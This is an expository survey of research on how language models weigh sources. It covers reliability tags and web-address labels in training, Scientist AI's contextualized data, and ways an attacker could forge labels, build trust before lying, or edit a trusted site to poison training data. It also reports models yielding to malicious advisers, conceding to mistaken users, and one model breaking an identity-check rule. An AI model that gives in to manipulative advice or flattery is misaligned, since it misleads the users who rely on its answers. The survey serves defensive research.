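A label on a training document can change what a model learns only if other documents give the label a meaning. No other documents did so in Enkhbayar's data, and the model learned the flawed code along with the warnings against it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave a model two initially meaningless labels and evidence about which one marked reliable information. They then tested whether the model learned more from new documents with the reliable label.

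### Two tags with different records

The experiment taught a model random aliases, such as "xyz", for 4,000 famous people. The researchers wrote six questions about each person, using the alias in place of the name. Some training documents were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. The string "qwerty" is a source tag, which indicates where a document came from or how reliable it is. Other documents contained a question and its answer, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, so the model had to connect them across its training data.

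The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and questions together. For 1,000 aliases, the definitions carried one tag and always agreed with the answers. For another 1,000, they carried a second tag and never agreed. A definition might state that abc was Socrates, for example, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK.
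2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, and saw no questions about them. Only the tag indicated whether a definition was worth using.

The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases to test how far it had internalized each definition, meaning how far it treated the definition as true when answering related questions. Over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags, the model internalized definitions with the reliable tag slightly more than those with the unreliable tag, and the difference was statistically significant.

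The model predicted the text of both sets of definitions about equally well, so it hadn't simply failed to memorise the unreliable ones. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and here it arose from ordinary training, not from a procedure designed to produce it.

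The first stage seems to matter even when the tags have a plain meaning. In a side test, the researchers skipped it and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model then relied more on the "is" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about the person's country or other attributes.

The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model can't detect that the answers contradict "abc is Socrates" unless it has learned something about Socrates. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. The detailed results for T5, which has a different architecture, were unclear, and one two-stage test showed no effect.

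The effect was weaker with larger batches, where the model processed more examples before each change to its parameters. When the researchers put all the data into one batch, the effect nearly disappeared, but the model also became worse at answering every kind of question.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags widened. But the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. Learning only to ignore the unreliable tag wouldn't explain the result either, because the model should then have done equally well with the other two. The researchers have no explanation. When they trained a model on all the data in a single stage, it did better with the reliable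 tag than with the third.

### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that the initial stage of training may have brought the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag closer to the gradients of the questions about them. A document's gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that document more probable. If a definition's gradient points in much the same direction as those of its questions, learning the definition also improves the answers.

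The researchers checked this after the first stage, using definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were better aligned for the reliable tag, as measured by the angle between them. Training in small batches is known to favour aligned gradients, which would explain why larger batches weakened the effect. However, the distance between the gradients showed no such advantage, perhaps because the reliable tag's gradients were also longer. The evidence from batch size is also hard to interpret, because there was a general decline with large batches.

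The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn to retrieve only one kind when it answers a question. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the tag on an alias's definition from the model's internal activity during a question. With definitions in the standard word order, the classifier did no better than guessing. So the model probably doesn't retrieve the tag and then use or ignore the definition accordingly, though it may still retrieve reliable definitions more easily.

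This resembles Heyes's account of selective trust in children, which also involves no judgement of the source. The five-year-olds who changed their minds about the "Mido" could do so because they remembered who had said what. This suggests that a model which keeps a claim but loses its tag could not revise the claim if the source later proved unreliable.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Web pages already come with a source tag in their address. Earlier researchers had added such tags to training text mainly to control a model's style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used web addresses to make ordinary pretraining more efficient. The paper gives the example of Apple executive Tim Cook, who appears online in both biographies and jokes about cooking. A model that sees the address first can better predict which kind of text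 will follow.

The MeCo method puts a site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The loss covers only the document, so the model doesn't have to learn to predict the address. The last 10% omits the addresses, because a model trained only on documents with addresses does badly when they are missing.

A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. MeCo therefore needed a third less data, although Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

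The address can also steer a trained model. On a set of common-sense questions, a MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting a made-up address, "factquizmaster.com", before general-knowledge questions also improved the answers. The model had evidently learned what kinds of text go with what kinds of address, and could imitate a better or worse source depending on the address in the prompt.

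When the MeCo researchers replaced each web address with a random string, the average score was exactly the same, so the model needed only a marker of which documents came from the same place, not a recognisable name such as Wikipedia. They suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or may just organise its training data more neatly without learning which groups of documents are useful. Their experiments don't settle which, so they don't show that MeCo teaches models which sites to believe.

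Later studies disagree about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. A model given each page's full web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality or topic didn't speed up training in this way, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The researchers also couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests.

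Training with addresses helped only when each test question came with five worked examples. With the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the standard model 46.7%. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, revised the finding about quality. The original scores had sorted pages into three levels. With scores given to one decimal place, quality labels also let a model match the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. But the program that assigns the scores rates how educational a page looks, and a page can look educational and still be wrong. Full addresses may also help for a reason unrelated to reliability, because the end of an address often summarises the page and so makes the text easier to predict.

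*Source-aware training* (2024), by Khalifa and colleagues, puts an identifier after each training document so that the model can later cite the document it learned something from. A citation lets the reader check the source, but the model may have learned just as much from a bad document as from a good one.

### When labels hurt

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a drawback to labels, which may explain why addresses helped only with longer prompts. They trained models on artificial languages, whose grammars they could control completely. Each grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each, giving 32 combinations. They put labels before half of the training sentences to identify the rules at none, one, three or all five levels.

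The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without any labels, and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels nearly always failed. The labels had identified the grammar during training, so these models had not learned to infer it from a few symbols. When given more symbols, they could identify the grammar, and those trained with labels for one or three levels then often did better than the model trained without labels.

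If web text works the same way, source labels could weaken a skill that helps models detect unreliable text. A model that always sees the web address can rely on it instead of learning to recognise a careless website from its style. The labelled models did worst on short prompts without labels, and users' questions are usually short and arrive without an address. However, an artificial grammar is far simpler than the web, and Higuchi and colleagues didn't test whether models could recognise reliable sources.

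### Faster learning and better judgement

Most of these pretraining studies measured how quickly a model learns rather than how well it resists false text. The nine benchmarks in the two studies by Fan's group cover general knowledge, common sense and language, and none tests truthfulness. Higuchi's group measured only grammar.

MeCo comes closest, because one of its ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a misconception. The MeCo model scored 38.5% and the standard model 35.2%. But a standard model trained longer, on 240 billion tokens, scored 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from learning faster. The remaining 0.7 points could easily be noise, given at most 1,000 questions and a single run. Gao and colleagues also didn't plant false documents under different addresses to see which ones the model would internalize.

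The experiment with aliases did measure something like resistance, since the model relied less on definitions from a source that had been wrong. But false definitions still had some effect in the first stage, when the model answered new questions about aliases with false definitions slightly less accurately than questions about aliases with no definition, although its training included five correct answers about each person. The definitions were also artificial, and because the aliases were made up, no accurate documents elsewhere could contradict them.

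A more direct test would add the same false claims to two copies of a pretraining set, placing them under addresses whose other text is usually accurate in one copy and usually inaccurate in the other. A model that had learned to judge sources should repeat the claims less often when trained on the second copy. Training a third model on the same text without addresses would show how much of the difference came from the addresses.

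### Recording claims as claims

Tags and addresses leave a false sentence unchanged in the training data and affect only how much weight the model gives it. Contextualization instead rewrites the data so that each claim is recorded as something a named source said, not as a fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this method the basis of Scientist AI, a system proposed by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The main aim is to build an AI system that makes honest predictions without acquiring goals of its own, but the method is also relevant to misleading data.

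Every record in a contextualized dataset must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, and where and when they said it. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation is treated as a communication act.

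In Bengio and colleagues' example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society made this claim on its website in 2025. The system can learn safely from that record because it is true, while leaving open whether the Earth really is accelerating upwards. Naming the speaker also turns "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into a true statement that a particular person said it.

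The system's central component, the predictor, estimates

P(y | x, D)

where D is the contextualized dataset, y is a statement that could be true or false, and x is whatever the user wants to assume. Unlike an ordinary language model, the predictor estimates whether a statement is true, given everything that people are on record as having said and everything that anyone has measured. A user could also ask it what the Flat Earth Society would say, but that would be a separate question with a different answer.

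Most records only report what people said, so the predictor needs a way to learn whether their claims are true. A second component, the explainer, generates possible reasons for each record. When the record is a claim, one of these reasons must be that the claim is true. Others might be that the speaker was mistaken or had something to sell. The predictor gives each reason a probability, and training favours explanations that account for many records at once. The predictor therefore makes inferences about facts and sources together, as a suspicious customer does when listening to an adviser, but across the entire training set.

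An invented example shows how the method could help. Ten websites all claim that a herb cures colds. Each would make the claim with a probability of 60% if it were true and 30% if it were false. If the sites are independent, their agreement favours the claim by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1. If a single company runs all ten and decides once what they will say, the ratio is only 2 to 1. If the predictor initially assigns a 10% chance to the single company, the ratio is about 2.2 to 1, because ten sites with one owner are much more likely to agree than ten independent ones. Contextualization keeps the records needed for this reasoning, but the explainer still has to generate the hypothesis that the sites might share an owner.

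### What Bengio and colleagues prove

The 2026 paper on Scientist AI is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and contextualizing billions of web pages would be a large task. They label the paper's mathematical proofs, informal arguments and assumptions as such.

The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give with unlimited computing power. One proof shows that, with enough training, the predictor will almost never be confident of something about which the posterior is uncertain. The proof assumes that training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior on the questions users ask, and the result follows from this assumption in a few lines.

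The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm even behind safety checks. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The researchers argue that both numbers are small but don't prove it.

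Neither result limits how often the posterior itself is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on its prior assumptions, its design and its data, and not on the effects those answers would have. Such a predictor can still be mistaken if its data are misleading.

The accuracy argument also depends on untested assumptions about meaning. The researchers expect "this claim is true" to become a useful explanation for many records, since facts often cause people to make the same claim in different places. They also expect the predictor to give the phrase its ordinary meaning, rather than something like "most people say this". They suggest checking this by comparing the predictor's answers to factual and communication-act versions of the same claim. Another possible experiment is to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, although their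 own design would not start from an existing model.

For misleading data, the theory's most important requirement is that nobody has chosen the observations adversarially. Bengio and colleagues think contextualization would make it hard to steer the predictor towards a particular harm by selecting data, but they do not analyze such attacks.

### Attacks on source labels

None of the experiments in these papers was designed to test an attacker who targets the labels, so we have to infer the likely results from how each method works. An attacker might forge a label, earn trust before lying, or take over a source that is already trusted.

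The random tags are the easiest to forge. Anyone who can write the six characters of the reliable tag gets its full benefit, because the model has no other information about the source. Web addresses are safer, since the developer's own software records where each page came from. But MeCo adds the address as ordinary text, so an attacker could start a page with a line in the same format that names Wikipedia. Fan's group instead put the address between special markers they added to the model's vocabulary. Page text shouldn't be able to reproduce these markers, provided the developer's software never converts ordinary text into them.

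An attacker could also register a new address that sounds authoritative. The success of "factquizmaster.com" in prompts suggests that this might influence a model, though nobody has shown that it would during training. Replacing addresses with random strings would remove the clue, apparently without hurting performance. The new site might still benefit from being unfamiliar, because the model in the alias experiment learned more from a tag it had never seen than from one that had always been right.

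In contextualization, the label is part of the record, and the formal theory assumes that every record is true. If an article carries a false byline and the dataset lists the supposed author as the writer, the record is false. A careful system would record only that a certain website published the article under that name, which leaves open who wrote it.

A label summarises a source's past, so a source can earn trust before it misleads. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something close to this by varying how often each tag was right. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model internalized the first tag's false definitions more than the second tag's true ones, even though its training included answers that contradicted the false definitions. This suggests that a source could get a model to accept one false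 statement by publishing nineteen true ones. The effect could be smaller on other questions, because the test asked only for the name behind an alias, which a model might answer by repeating the definition.

Contextualization could do better because it records who made each claim, where and when. The predictor could learn that a site is accurate about sport and inaccurate about its owner's products, but only if it has some way to check claims about the products. Suppose a source either is always honest or lies only about one yes-or-no question whose answer nobody can check. If the predictor starts with a 10% chance of the second possibility, a thousand correct answers to other questions will leave it at 10%. If both answers to the uncheckable question seemed equally likely beforehand, the source's answer has a 90% chance of being right.

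In the third attack, someone alters pages on a site that is usually reliable, for example by editing Wikipedia just before a developer copies it. The label is still accurate, so a model that has learned to favour the site will learn more from the false text than it would have without labels. A single label for a large site also makes the problem harder to detect, because falsehoods on one subject barely change the site's overall accuracy. A contextualized dataset that recorded the time of each edit could help if it also contained earlier or later versions of the page.

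The worst case for contextualization is a false entry among the factual observations, because the predictor takes measurements as given but treats claims as evidence to be explained. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include observations from medical studies, so fabricated patient data could enter as fact. They acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors, such as wrongly specified observations, and recommend checking data quality and making the predictor less certain where safety is at stake. Recording more measurements as communication acts, such as "the hospital reported this result", would give an attacker fewer ways to insert false facts, but it would also leave fewer established facts for assessing sources.

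A company can mislead a learner by publishing only selected truths, without using any of these attacks. A contextualized dataset would accurately record that journals had published the two vilazodone articles. To allow for the five missing trials, the predictor would have to infer from other records that companies run more trials than they publish and that successful ones are more likely to be published. The formal theory includes variables that represent which statements end up in the dataset, but it treats them as having no causes inside the model. The model would have to include the company's reasons for publishing as causes of the articles themselves, and the explainer would have to propose those reasons when it had only the records of two successful trials to explain.

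## How language models treat motivated advice at the time of use

Suppose a company pays bloggers to write that its pills improve memory. A user pastes one of these posts, including its sponsorship notice, into a prompt and asks whether to buy the pills. A language model can infer from the prompt that the blogger would have praised the pills whether or not they worked. The source is visible in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change when it makes this inference.

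Training the model on the posts would instead change its parameters. When a user later asks what improves memory, the prompt contains no post or notice for the model to assess. The parameters may hold the posts' claim without any usable record of its source.

A model can learn to distrust sponsored posts in general, because its training text includes plenty of people who doubt salespeople, and still absorb what particular posts claimed. Source tags and other changes to training are meant to keep models from absorbing such claims. A test that puts advice in the prompt measures only how a model handles sources it can see, so a good score doesn't rule out harm from similar text in training. To measure both, a researcher could train a model on the sponsored posts, then ask it about the pills they promote, with and without a post in the prompt.

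### Invented advisers and real adverts

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models from 2024 and early 2025 the stories about credit cards, houses and prescriptions that psychologists had used to test people. Like the people in the original study, each model rated the recommended options, the advisers' concern for the listener and the value of the rewards. The researchers then used the Bayesian model of benevolence to predict each language model's ratings of the options from its other ratings, and compared the predictions with the actual ratings.

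The predictions correlated with the ratings at .79 to .91 for four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about .7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only .33. DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent when it received the advice itself (.79), but not when a user described the same advice and asked for help (−.14).

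The benchmark takes each model's own view of the advisers as given, so it tests consistency rather than whether the model trusts the right people. A model that judged strangers more caring than close friends could still score well.

A simpler experiment also suggests that more reasoning doesn't always bring more caution. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. They then saw either advice from another player, who was free to lie, or that player's real answer, which they had spied on. Both models sensibly moved their estimates further towards the spied answer than towards the advice. But when Wu and colleagues asked them to reason before revising, they moved further towards the other player's number in every condition, and more than 60% of the way in three cases out of four. People in the original study had moved about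 35% of the way. Some of the extra movement was probably justified, since the models' first guesses were right less often than people's.

The researchers then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the deal to the channel. Across these models and four ways of prompting them, the ratings' correlations with the Bayesian predictions ranged from −.01 to .19, so the predictions accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, 8 of them significantly, but the highest was only .31.

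These low figures don't show that the adverts fooled the models. In the stories, only the adviser and the reward change, so any change in the rating must come from them. The adverts also differ in what they sell and what they claim about it, and a careful listener would consider both. Every segment had a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in the credit card story, where some advisers had nothing to gain. A clearer test would give models the same praise with and without a sponsor.

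Wu and colleagues suspect that long transcripts distract models from the channel's motives, because the fit tended to be better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. That comparison is shaky because six of the 24 correlations behind it are zero to 14 decimal places, which suggests that the fitted Bayesian model made the same prediction for every advert in those groups.

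### Bad advice in realistic tasks

For *Under the Influence*, Robinson and colleagues tested newer models on decisions that have a right answer. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, worked on three kinds of task:

- **Web navigation (4 tasks):** find a safe download of a video game by following links between pages copied from real websites, some of which spread viruses.
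- **Online commerce (10 tasks):** choose the best of four listings for an item while avoiding a scam.
- **Code merging (10 tasks):** choose which of four proposed changes to a program fixes a security flaw.

Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. It had the right answer, and the researchers instructed it either to help or to mislead. They told the six models only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

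| Task | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online commerce | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice cut the models' success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. Benevolent advice had less room to make a difference because the models already succeeded 71% of the time. It closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score, while malicious advice removed 57% of the successes. The models were therefore influenced by both kinds of advice and not especially by malicious advice.

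A model's skill at a task only weakly predicted its resistance to malicious advice. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the correlation between success without advice and success under malicious advice was .28, but with so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −.2 and .7. Results for single models are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate under bad advice fell from 75% to zero in web navigation and only from 70% to 60% in code merging, but there were only four web tasks, so each one changes the rate by 25 points.

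The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. The researchers had them rate the recommended action before acting, on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust the adviser, not because they can't judge the advice. The overall averages fit this conclusion, but the models' judgement was weaker in some cases. Claude Opus 4.8 gave malicious advice an average rating of only −0.17, and in web navigation the six models gave benevolent advice an average of only 0.05.

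Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between ability and use. They gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. An honest interval would be about 4 points wide. When the models reviewed this claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Within the discussion, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method still gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics did. (The 74% also covers two other subjects, in one of which the models rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation.)

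Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the models that came to rely less on impossible statistics generally relied less on valid ones too. But their figures suggest that some models were more selective than that. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate and 0 means siding with the others, the checklist cut GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Two of the smaller models came to rely more on both.

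### The vigilance harness

If a model can judge an action but the adviser's arguments sway it, one remedy is to hide the arguments while it judges. The "vigilance harness" in *Under the Influence* is a program that does this through separate queries to the model. For each decision, it works as follows:

1. One query extracts the action that the advice recommends.
2. Another query, which leaves out the advice itself, asks the model to rate where that action would lead. The rating v runs from −1 to 1.
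3. A further query, which leaves out both the advice and the rating, asks the model what it would do on its own.
4. The program updates λ, its estimate of the adviser's benevolence. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, and λ moves part of the way towards it:

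   λ<sub>new</sub> = λ + α|v|(posterior − λ)

5. The program gives the recommended action a score of λ and the model's own choice a score of τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds unaided. The action with the higher score wins.

The researchers set α to 0.5. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A rating of 0.6 gives a posterior of 0.8 and raises λ to 0.59, which is still below τ, so the program still prefers the model's own choice. A rating of −0.6 lowers λ to 0.41. From this starting point, a single piece of advice can only move λ to a value between 0.25 and 0.75, and only a rating of about 0.9 or more raises it above τ.

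These limits explain the results at other values of τ. At 0.2, a first piece of advice always overrides the model's own choice, however badly the model rates that advice. In online commerce and code merging, which each involve only one decision, success was 0% with a malicious adviser and 100% with a benevolent one. At 0.8, a first piece of advice can never override the model's own choice, and success in both tasks stayed within about two percentage points of what the models achieved alone.

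For the main comparison, the researchers set τ to each model's measured success rate. As a simpler safeguard, they also tried warning the model in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the recommendation only if it seemed correct.

| Condition | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30.6% | 91.1% |
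| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No advice at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness undid most of the harm from bad advice, but it kept only about 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added. On these averages, it does little better than ignoring the adviser. If the model can't tell which kind of adviser it has, the harness gives the best result only when about 32% to 39% of advisers are malicious. The model would do better without the safeguard if the share were lower, and better without an adviser if it were higher.

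Results for code merging were more encouraging. With the harness, models succeeded 83% of the time with good advice and 63% with bad advice, compared with 67% unaided, so the harness kept about half of the benefit. The models had rated good advice about code at 0.92 on average, high enough to override most models' own choices.

These figures come from 24 tasks and one adviser model, so other tasks could easily shift or remove that narrow range. The harness also depends on how well the model rates moves. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, where models rated bad moves less accurately, the simple warning worked better. The harness might work better when the same adviser returns many times, because λ would build up a record, but only one of the three main tasks, web navigation, involved repeated advice.

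### Yielding less without discerning more

The warning helped models against bad advisers by 18.1 points and cost them 15.6 points with good ones. Much of its effect may therefore have been to make them follow less advice of any kind. To separate discernment from general reluctance, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They studied users who challenge a model's answer, and measured how often the model gives in when the user is right (H) and when the user is wrong (F). From these they calculate

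d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how much more readily the model gives in to a correct user than to a mistaken one. The other measure, c, captures readiness to concede. It is negative for a model that gives in easily and positive for one that resists.

Suppose three invented models each face 100 users who correct a wrong answer and 100 who dispute a right one.

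| Model | Gives in to correct users | Gives in to mistaken users | d′ | c | Right answers at the end, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliant | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 130 |
| Stubborn | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 130 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |

The stubborn model is no better than the pliant one at telling mistaken users from correct ones, and it ends with the same number of right answers because it avoids 50 bad changes but misses 50 good ones. A test that counted only how often models give in to mistaken users would still rank it first. The discerning model gives in twice as often as the stubborn one overall and does better.

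Basta and colleagues tested seven language models on questions that each model had consistently answered either correctly or incorrectly. Simulated users disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook, but offered no argument. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling when the user was right, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral 3 scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which left too little variation to estimate its d′ reliably.

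When users cited a textbook instead of simply disagreeing, five of the seven models became more likely to concede and four of them became less discerning. Correct users cited real textbooks and mistaken users cited invented ones, yet DeepSeek gave in to 97% of the mistaken users who cited one. More forceful wording generally had little further effect.

The researchers also tried a prompt telling models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a sound argument supported the change. With this prompt, GPT-6 Luna behaved somewhat like the stubborn model. When users claimed expertise, it gave in to mistaken users less often (0.7% of the time, down from 6.7%), but it also accepted fewer valid corrections (32%, down from 61%). Its d′ rose only from 1.75 to 1.86, well within the margin of error. If users were right half the time, the prompt would lower its share of right answers from about 77%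 to 66%.

One weakness of these measurements is that the right and wrong answers came from different questions. If the questions a model got wrong were harder for it, that could affect how readily it changes its answer, apart from any judgement of the user.

A model that gives in to pressure about facts may still follow rules about actions. In a second study, the models played customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule in 960 conversations per model without valid confirmation. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every right answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule, mostly after users claimed authority. The study used only one kind of scenario, and the task was easier because the models had an explicit rule and a verification result that the user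 couldn't alter, so they didn't have to decide whether to take the user's word.

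## What suspicion costs and when it misleads

The prompt that told GPT-6 Luna to insist on a sound argument protected it from mistaken users, but also made it refuse corrections it needed. The doctor who sees three of a clinic's ten patients faces the same trade-off, and we can quantify it with Bayes' rule. The treatment works in either 70% or 30% of patients, and the doctor initially considers the two rates equally likely. Suppose reports arrive from one clinic after another, each showing three successes, and the doctor waits until the odds in favour of the higher rate reach 99 to 1.

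| What the doctor assumes about the clinics | Likelihood ratio of each report | Reports needed | Chance that promoters of the poorer treatment could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick patients at random | 12.7 | 2 | 38% |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of being a promoter | 2.1 | 7 | 3% |
| All are promoters | 1.6 | 10 | 0.8% |

If every clinic actually picks at random, a fully suspicious doctor needs five times as many reports as a trusting one. If every clinic is a promoter and the treatment is poor, a trusting doctor has a 38% chance of becoming more than 99% sure of the wrong answer after two reports. The middle row applies only when the reports come from different clinics. If one clinic sends them all and the doctor gives it a 50% chance of being a promoter, the doctor needs ten reports, because a run of perfect reports soon makes a promoter the more likely explanation.

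Suspicion does more harm than the table shows, because honest clinics don't always report three successes. If the treatment works in 70% of patients, 44% of random picks of three patients will show two successes and a failure. A doctor who thinks the clinic is a promoter will count such a report 161 to 1 against the treatment, as before. Honest reports about a good treatment will therefore soon make this doctor almost certain that the treatment is poor.

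Giving every new clinic a 50% chance of being a promoter is not much better. If all the clinics are honest and the treatment is good, their reports raise and lower the doctor's odds by amounts that almost exactly cancel on average, so more reports won't help the doctor work out whether the treatment is good. The harm comes from keeping the 50% fixed. A doctor who kept a tally would notice that the mix of reports fits neither a good treatment nor a poor one if half the clinics were promoters, and would lower the 50%.

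### When a check is worth its cost

Instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, the doctor could check it. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of acting on a false claim, T the cost of passing up a true one, and k the cost of a check that settles the matter. Accepting the claim costs (1 − p)F on average, rejecting it costs pT, and checking it costs k. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice when

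k/T < p < 1 − k/F

Suppose F and T are both 10 and k is 1. The doctor should then check any claim with a probability between 10% and 90%. Three successes reported by a trusted clinic make the higher success rate 93% likely, so the doctor should accept that claim without a check. The same report makes it 68% likely if the clinic has a 50% chance of being a promoter, and 62% likely if the clinic is a known promoter, so both reports are worth checking. Checking is never worthwhile when k is more than FT/(F + T), which is 5 in this example.

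Few checks are perfect. If this one passes every true claim but misses a fifth of false ones, the misses add 0.64 to the expected loss of a doctor who is 68% sure the claim is true. The total expected loss from checking is then 1.64, still below the 3.2 for accepting the claim and the 6.8 for rejecting it. The children who looked under more zorpies' glasses only had to tap to check, so even slight doubt justified it.

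### The dogmatism paradox

By this rule, a learner who is nearly certain has little reason to check. An argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke goes further and seems to allow such a learner to ignore counter-evidence altogether. Kripke reasons that if someone knows p, they know that any evidence against p is misleading, because it points away from the truth. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading, so anyone who knows p may disregard all future evidence against it. According to *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Kripke first presented the argument in a Cambridge lecture in 1972 and published a revised version in 2011. Gilbert Harman set it out in print in 1973.

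Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge on which the argument depends. A person who knows p may stop knowing it after meeting strong evidence against it, and then they no longer know that this evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a similar loss. A teacher announces a surprise test for Monday, Wednesday or Friday. If Thursday comes without a test, the students can no longer know that the announcement is true, although they have forgotten nothing.

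Probabilities show why the reply works. Suppose the doctor is 99% sure that the treatment is the good one. They can be at least as sure that either no bad report will come or any that comes will be misleading, since this is true whenever the treatment is good. But much of that confidence may come from expecting no bad report. Now a clinic that the doctor trusts picks ten patients at random, and only three have recovered. The odds that the treatment is good fall from 99:1 to about 3.3:1, so there is now a 77% chance that the treatment is good and hence that the report is misleading.

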